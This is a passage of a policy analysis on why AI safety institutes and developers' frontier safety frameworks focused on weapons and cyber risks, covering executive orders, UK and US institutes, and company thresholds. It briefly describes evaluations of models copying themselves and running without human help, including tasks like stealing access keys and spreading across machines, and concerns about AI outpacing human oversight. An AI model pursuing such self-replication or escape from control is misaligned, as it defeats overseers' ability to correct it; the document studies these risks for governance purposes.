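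Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023) summarised in Fortune another Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Cruz's letter, the Horizon Institute for Public Service places such staff with the foundation's money, and Matheny sat on its board. A fellow in a senator's office has no part in writing a presidential order, though one in an agency might comment on a draft. None of these accounts identifies a Horizon fellow who worked on section 4.

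The commercial version of the accusation is that all this served the leading AI companies. Moskovitz was indeed a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in September 2023 Matheny was one of the five trustees who oversee the company. But Cruz is wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", because its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The order's duties also fell mainly on the largest developers. The reporting rule exempted models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, unless they were biological models, so it hardly burdened small competitors. Gupta and Reddie argue more subtly that when regulation depends on assets that a few companies control, those companies gain influence over which risks regulators notice.

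### Influence on the order and the reality of the risk

By 2026 the argument had become part of a wider fight over effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritise preventing catastrophes. Many people around Open Philanthropy belong to it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and how critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

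Fox News cited the order's statement that AI's benefits require "mitigating its substantial risks" as an example of the movement's influence. This is weak evidence, because almost anyone who regulates a technology could have written that statement, and in the order it comes right after a list of harms that begins with fraud and discrimination.

RAND's influence is clearer in the requirements of section 4 than in the choice of subjects. The 10^26 threshold, the reports on computing clusters and the screening of synthetic DNA all appeared in Alstott's testimony before they appeared in the order. The focus on biology and cyber has a longer history and should not be attributed entirely to RAND's work on the order. Those subjects already led the list that companies and officials had agreed in July, and White House staff had been in contact with the toxic-molecule researchers in March 2022. Matheny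 and his colleagues may well have influenced the focus earlier, since they belonged to the fairly small group that had been raising these dangers for years.

None of this is direct evidence about whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, and people can be right regardless of who funds them. RAND later studied the question with Gryphon, and their preliminary results showed no significant advantage from chatbots on the scientific side of planning an attack. The results cast some doubt on Alstott's testimony, but the study also casts some doubt on the theory that RAND was manufacturing a threat, since an organisation trying to do that would have had little reason to run the comparison.

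The money probably made some risks easier for the government to act on. The White House wrote a very long order within a few months of the July announcement, and organisations with well-funded staff, former officials and draft provisions on biology and computing power were ready to help. Civil rights groups had material too, such as the administration's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the order drew on it. But the blueprint set out principles for how organisations should use AI, with no threshold or list of dangerous capabilities that an official could copy into a rule for developers.

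### Revocation in January 2025

The reporting rule never became routine. Commerce proposed a permanent version only in September 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 and raised the network speed at which a cluster would have to be reported, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

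Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order. Six weeks before the change of government, Buchanan predicted at CSIS "far more continuity than not" on infrastructure, safe systems and competition with China, with disagreements mostly over AI in domestic agencies. Trump revoked the whole order after taking office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, directed senior officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models.

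## Why did the national AI safety institutes start with weapons and cyber?

By the time Biden signed his order in October 2023, the British government had spent months building a team to test models itself. The team began with a different job, as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers announced £100 million for it in April 2023 and later told the UK Parliament that it would help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

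The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report the same day. The report gave two examples of dangerous models, one that writes software well enough to add to cyber threats and one that understands biology well enough to add to biological threats. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wanted a neutral body to develop the tests because otherwise companies might be "marking their own homework".

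Hogarth also announced an advisory board. Three of its seven initial members worked on national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were Matt Clifford, who was preparing an international summit for the prime minister, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. None of the seven specialised in discrimination or privacy. The board gave the focus on security three senior advocates, but it was probably not the origin of that focus, since Hogarth said he had invited the officials because several of the risks already touched on national security.

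The taskforce's outside partners included the security company Trail of Bits, which worked on cyber risks, and RAND, whose team included Jeff Alstott. Twelve days later, Alstott gave the US Senate the recommendations that resemble parts of Biden's order. In October the taskforce signed a contract with Gryphon Scientific, Rocco Casagrande's firm, according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Two of the organisations behind the American warnings about biology were therefore also helping the British government, so agreement between the two countries is weaker evidence than it looks.

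One partner, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, worked on social harms. Its founders joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations". But at the end of October, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) described the network's 11 partners as spread across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, two days after Biden signed his order. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

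The signatories dealt with everyday harms first. They listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that needed attention, noted the danger of deceptive content, and called all of these "critically important" and urgent. They then turned to the most capable general-purpose models and wrote that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Next, they named disinformation as a risk that such models might amplify. The declaration does not mention chemical, nuclear or any other weapons.

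The countries at Bletchley welcomed work on bias and privacy in existing forums, but for frontier models they set out their own agenda of shared research, evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. A government that wanted to follow up on Bletchley by testing something would therefore have started with cyber and biology, even though the declaration describes both groups of risks as urgent.

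Testing also depended on the companies. According to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, nine of them agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release. He also writes that just before the summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information.

### A broad remit and a narrower set of tests

At the summit the UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate that covered far more than security. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

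The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four likely areas for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, including cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and weapons acquisition
- societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and its security
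- loss of control

The paper also made a practical distinction between the first two. Societal evaluations might take place partly after release, using records of how people used a model and what went wrong. A team with access to a model before release has no such records. It can test straight away whether the model can find a security flaw, but it would have to simulate users to test how the model treats them.

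Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) made the list more specific. It said that testing before release would concentrate on "the areas where we add most value" and singled out two kinds of misuse: chemical and biological capabilities, and cyber offence. Societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards stayed on the list. The institute said it had chosen areas where the risks were "significant and plausible" and where it had the skills or could find a partner that did. By the institute's own account, then, available expertise shaped the list, and many of its partners came from biosecurity and cybersecurity.

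Its evidence on misuse was modest. Chatbots often gave users about the same level of information as a web search, though they could sometimes coach a user through a problem. The cyber findings were based on experts' judgement, with no comparison group working without a chatbot.

The institute also found evidence of bias in a chatbot's career advice. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked the chatbot to recommend a career for each one. In one example, when a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the chatbot recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figure fell to 13%, and the chatbot usually recommended becoming a historian. This is only one example, but it included a controlled comparison, which the cyber work lacked. So a shortage of evidence can't explain why bias came lower on the list.

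In May 2024 the institute published its first results from technical tests, which it had run in April on publicly available models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which now carries the institute's later name, lists the four subjects as cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The institute had dropped societal impacts, at least from this round, perhaps partly because of staffing. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had moved to a looser collaboration by February, and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield had only just arrived to lead the societal work. At about this time the institute also announced a programme to make society more resilient to AI risks, so it had not abandoned the subject.

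### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

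Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government was not addressing a range of harms it had promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

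In the UK government's announcement of the new name, Hogarth said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". That is mostly right about the tests but wrong about the institute as a whole. Cyber and biology were the taskforce's first examples of danger, and weapons and cyber made up half the subjects in the April 2024 exercise. But the founding paper included bias as a subject in its own right, and the institute had published the careers experiment. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, added that it had invited grant applications on societal risks. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with removing a subject from its remit unless work on that subject had already become marginal.

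Meyer thought the change was part of a British effort to align with President Trump. The timing supports this view. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Trump's administration was hostile to diversity policies, so dropping bias would have been an easy concession. American politics may explain why ministers publicly excluded bias in 2025, but it does not explain why security came first, because the priority on weapons and cyber dated from 2023, under a different prime minister and a different president.

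Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his own reasons in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee. He wrote that capabilities relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and that the public expected a body like this to concentrate on serious risks. He gave no figures for either claim. Kyle said his department was handling bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination. Neither involved government testers checking new frontier models for bias before release.

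Kyle's letter also corrected Meyer's suspicion that the institute was no longer interested in loss of control. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said that the government must not ignore these risks.

### What the British institute does in 2026

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute closer to the centre of government, into the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for disinformation and online safety went to the culture department, and the government's equality office went to the ministry for housing and local government, so security risks and social risks now fall under different ministries.

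The AI Security Institute's research is broader than that division suggests. The institute lists six risk areas, which do not include discrimination: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Its researchers on human influence study how chatbots change people's opinions and why models flatter their users.

Cyber makes up a large share of the AI Security Institute's recent work. In 2026 the institute published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks, measured how quickly models' cyber skills were growing, and compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be a top AI officer at GCHQ. When asked about his fears, though, he spoke about AI's mimicry of human behaviour.

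Loss of control has become a much larger concern. In October 2026, the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents caused by AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later, Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute, which warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) notes that the institute said it was highly uncertain about this.

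The British institute still has no legal power to demand a model, so it can lose access to new ones. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British access returned after 17 days.

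### The American institute and the 2024 memorandum

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the standards agency that Biden had just told to develop benchmarks for cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the institute started with those two subjects. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen, compared with about £100 million and dozens of researchers at the British institute. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and Christiano, from the British advisory board, became the American institute's head of AI safety the same month.

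In October 2024, the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the main point of contact for developers and divided responsibility for testing by subject and level of secrecy.

| Subject | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency |
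| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan it together |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | No agency named |

The deadlines show the priorities more clearly than the list of subjects. Biden gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperated. It had to examine whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. He set no deadline for testing models for discrimination. But within the same 180 days, the institute also had to write guidance for developers that covered,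 among other risks, societal ones such as harassment and impersonation.

The following month the institute set up an interagency task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. It brought in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

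In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the same subjects that had headed Biden's list. The department also told the centre to compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign ones, and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

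The centre returned to some social questions when it tested a rival country's models. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, measuring how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives as well as how they performed on cyber tasks. American testing has become more important since June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order asking developers for access to their strongest models before release.

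### What only a state can test

The British government gave its most distinctive argument for this focus in the institute's founding paper. It wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Hiring virologists and hackers does not give a company access to state secrets.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because American law restricts the design information that a company would need to check its model's answers. A correct answer might also be information the company is not allowed to hold. Under the 2024 memorandum, the developer would transfer its model to the Department of Energy, where cleared specialists could question it and check its answers in secure facilities. The memorandum required the department to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model.

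Governments also have intelligence about attackers, which may include where a terrorist group's chemists went wrong or which intrusion methods a foreign state uses. A tester with that information can check whether a model helps at the step where real attackers get stuck, while a company without it has to guess which step that is. The AI Security Institute made a similar case in a 2026 job advertisement, which said that a team studying AI agents would draw on "expertise only available within government". The same advertisement described the institute's models of loss-of-control risk as far less developed than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers can usually design a better test when they already know how the harm would happen, which favours the older subjects of weapons and cybersecurity.

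But secrecy explains less about the institutes' choices than it seems to. The American memorandum assigned unclassified testing to the AI Safety Institute and most of the secret work to other agencies. The British institute relied on private firms for much of its early testing, and measured progress in biology with 101 microbiology questions. Companies were running similar tests. If secrecy had decided the order, nuclear weapons should have come first, but the British institute's 2024 plan had no nuclear workstream.

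Governments also hold information about social harms that developers lack, such as tax records, discrimination complaints and data on who receives benefits. They could use it to build unusually realistic tests of how a model treats poor applicants or ethnic minorities. Governments' unique knowledge is therefore a reason for them to test for weapons risks, but not a reason to leave out social harms.

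It may matter just as much that the arrangement was voluntary. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so each needed to offer something in return. An evaluation informed by the intelligence agencies gives a developer a warning it could not have got elsewhere, whereas a government finding that the developer's chatbot steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy mostly brings bad publicity. No company is on record as having refused access for that reason, but the institutes still had an incentive to start with weapons and cyber.

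### Institutes in other countries

Comparing countries offers a rough test of the argument from secrecy. If secrecy were the main cause, institutes in countries with large secret weapons programmes should concentrate on weapons, and institutes elsewhere should cover a wider range of risks.

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three are technical bodies without regulatory powers, and their work centres on safety evaluations, typically for cyber, chemical and biological misuse. The British process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced them, so they did not choose their focus independently. Some analysts had already criticised this type of institute for specialising too narrowly and neglecting fairness and bias.

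Japan's institute nevertheless took a broader approach in its own guidance. Its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety has ten headings, including fairness, privacy, misinformation and explainability, but none devoted to weapons. Japan has no nuclear arsenal, which fits the theory, though the institute also writes for ordinary businesses that use AI, which have more reason to worry about privacy than about biological weapons.

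Singapore made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. In late 2024 the country's media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models. The regulator ran it with Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that Chowdhury had co-founded. Canada committed C$50 million to an institute, but as of late 2024 its record was too short to show which risks it favoured.

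The EU's AI Office has a much wider job, because it helps enforce a law that covers the whole European market. It has a unit for AI safety and evaluates general-purpose models, but it can also make legal demands of developers, so it has less need to offer them something they want.

France fits the theory poorly. It has nuclear weapons, a large intelligence service and many secrets that a company could not obtain, yet Araujo and colleagues found that it had put innovation ahead of safety in its approach to AI. Secret knowledge enabled a government to test AI models for weapons risks, but its politicians still had to want an institute to do the testing.

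## How did developers' own frameworks fix the categories?

The institutes could test only the models that companies chose to give them, and the companies were meanwhile writing their own rules about what to test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025. All four are frontier safety frameworks, policies that link capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. The White House commitments had asked companies to look for certain dangers, and in these frameworks the companies also promised to act on what they found.

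### How a threshold works

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then". The developer names a threshold ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before any of its models has it. It then runs tests that should give a warning when a model comes close to that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must add stronger safeguards, usually against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.

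Anthropic (2023) based its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

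Anthropic had a numerical test for self-copying. It listed five computer tasks, as placeholders, that would each take an expert two to eight hours. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. Passing at least half the tasks would count as reaching the threshold. This was deliberately cautious. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing is:

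1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably improve such a model until it succeeded much more often. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, objects that a boundary like this is hard to translate into an amount of risk to society. Four of the five tasks involved some kind of attack or sabotage, such as stealing access keys or spreading a program across unprotected machines, so Anthropic's test of autonomy partly measured hacking ability.

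Anthropic had no equivalent number for biological weapons. It planned to work with specialists to decide which attacks to worry about, then which abilities would make those attacks much easier, and finally which measurable signs would reveal those abilities in a model. It still called biological weapons its "first area of effort" on misuse. Anthropic said it had concentrated on the catastrophes it expected earliest and thought it could assess reasonably well. Testability therefore helped to decide which risks Anthropic included, but it can't explain why biology came before cyber and the other weapons, because Anthropic hadn't finished tests for any of them.

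A model can become dangerous partway through training, so the timing of the tests mattered too. Anthropic promised to test whenever "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set each warning line at a level of ability that models would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A model just below the warning line at one test would then have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which left some room before the dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise margin. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges, on its page about the policy's history, that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin.

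OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below in every category once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

A list of worries becomes a testing programme when a company makes release depend on a threshold. The company then needs a test for that threshold, people to run it and a deadline. Harms without a threshold are often tested too, but no release has to wait for the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) makes this difference explicit. For weapons, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold or else add safeguards. For cyberattacks, which had no threshold, it promised testing "either pre- or post-deployment".

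### What counts as a catastrophe

Before choosing thresholds, each company had to decide how severe a harm its framework would cover. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. Anthropic said harm through "broader societal processes" was also important, but left it out of the policy. Other teams handled misinformation, bias and privacy. OpenAI used a similar definition, but referred to severe harm to "many individuals" without giving a number.

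These definitions are narrower than the one in the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, which also counted severe disruption of the social and political order. A pandemic would easily meet the companies' definitions, but an election corrupted with a model's help might not, because it might cause no deaths and no damage that economists could put a price on.

OpenAI also chose the categories on its first list to work as "tripwires". It had tried to find the smallest set such that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would set off at least one of them, so the list did not have to include every harm. OpenAI admitted that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and that it had grouped the risks partly for operational convenience.

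### The categories by version

| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | CBRN, starting with biology | Named, with a test to follow | Autonomous replication |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN | Under assessment, no threshold | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
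| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Persuasion; model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Autonomy; machine-learning research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta, 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | None |

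Every row of the table includes biological weapons. Most of the changes are in the last column, because companies have repeatedly redrawn the categories for what a model might do by itself. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its threshold for self-copying in 2024. It said it had set the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought this level of ability called for level 3 safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three categories and kept a threshold only for self-improvement, because it thought it had not yet worked out well enough how the other two would cause harm.

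Two of the frameworks also stopped setting thresholds for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved nuclear and radiological risks to its "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, and neither its changelog nor its announcement of the 2026 rewrite gives a reason for leaving out the rest.

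OpenAI's decision is unusually clear evidence that testability affects the list. A nuclear explosion would be severe, but severity is only one of the 2025 framework's five criteria for tracking a risk. Another is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The remaining three are that the harm is plausible, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

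OpenAI credited Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so help that an attacker could easily get elsewhere should not count. It lists three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons, ranging from small groups with little skill making known weapons to well-resourced teams developing new ones. Meta's category is the same as OpenAI's, but the three outcomes give testers a much better idea of what to look for.

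### Anthropic's missing threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic has tested its models for cyberattack capabilities since at least Claude 3, in early 2024, when it reported separate results for autonomy, biology and cyber. Yet its policy has never contained a finished cyber threshold. The 2023 version left the details for later. The 2024 version listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, because Anthropic did not yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards it should require.

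Anthropic distinguished CBRN weapons from cyberattacks by what defenders could do. It saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement" in defence if many more people could make CBRN weapons. But a model that finds security flaws can help the software's owner fix them, so stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary. The White House had made a similar allowance for defensive uses in the July 2023 commitments.

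Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has no cyber threshold, and it no longer lists capabilities under investigation. The company still tested Fable 5.1 at length for cyber skills and restricted them, and it includes cyber offence in a separate compliance framework that it wrote for a Californian law. Customers, regulators and a company's own alarm at what its model can do may therefore be enough to prompt tests without a threshold. But without one, an outsider reading Anthropic's voluntary policy cannot tell what level of hacking ability would oblige the company to act.

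OpenAI's framework has had cyber thresholds since its first version, which rated a model critical, the highest level, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, OpenAI lowered that threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It promised to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra.

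### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk of the same rank as weapons. It defined the levels by comparison with human efforts:

- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.
- **High:** as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country.
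- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

OpenAI was concerned partly because a model could produce, for almost nothing, very persuasive material that usually takes people a lot of work. OpenAI thought a model at the high level could dramatically affect elections, and that one at the critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

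On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It said that many of the problems involved needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for labelling AI-generated content, which it was helping to develop. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which covered only risks of severe harm. OpenAI now defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage on the scale Anthropic had named in 2023. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

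OpenAI did not go through the five criteria one by one, but its reference to severe harm suggests that severity was the main problem. This is a little odd, because OpenAI had included persuasion in 2023 under much the same definition of severe harm. Persuasion also fits badly with the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, since propaganda tends to work slowly and other people can answer it. OpenAI could apparently measure persuasion at least to some extent, because it had been publishing ratings.

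Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that recent models had already reached medium on persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model still rated high after safeguards. Dropping the persuasion category therefore removed a possible obstacle to its products, and critics could see that as the motive. No public evidence shows that it was, and OpenAI kept the cyber and biology categories, where its models were also improving and where it expected to need costly safeguards soon.

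In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had considered persuasion one of the best features of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category. This objection is strong because OpenAI created the research categories for risks that failed its criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and included nuclear weapons among them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

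Anthropic had already considered persuasion and left it out of its 2024 policy. In a footnote, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the addition as a way to apply its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The company could build on tests such as "Make-me-say", which it had been developing since at least 2023.

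The two companies had access to much the same published research, and neither cited a new finding about how much damage persuasive models do. They disagreed about whether manipulation could cause severe harm and whether a developer's framework was the right place to deal with it. These are judgements about what a framework should cover, and more test results would not necessarily settle them.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says deals with specific regulatory obligations. This document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The framework OpenAI designed for itself has no tiers for manipulation.

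### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparison

In May 2024, at the intergovernmental summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more joined later. Under the commitments, each company would set thresholds for severe risks but decide for itself which risks counted as severe.

By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and it is not a detached observer here, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, when its name was ARC Evals. It found that the most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its table of what each company covers gives these totals:

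| Subject | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10, or 11 including Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

The two companies that list discrimination are Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to METR, only their policies and that of the South Korean company Naver have no capability thresholds, so no framework with thresholds covers discrimination. This fits the argument that thresholds favour discrete abilities. Whether a model discriminates depends on where someone uses it and on whom, and it is hard to name a level of skill at which the problem begins. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone.

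The similarity of the other lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies read and borrow from one another's work. OpenAI acknowledged using Meta's criteria and said that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Anthropic said that conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum had helped it choose its priorities, along with commissioned research and the views of specialists and forecasters. A company that signed the Seoul commitments without already having a framework could save a lot of work by starting with another company's list.

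Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because they concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. The scores measure written promises, so a company might search for new dangers without having said so. But if its framework doesn't include a process for that search, it gives the company little reason to check whether its first list was wrong.

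### How firm the promises are

The "then" part of the if-then promise has become looser. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not meet its safety requirements in time. In its 2026 rewrite, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not follow the second list alone. It argued that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

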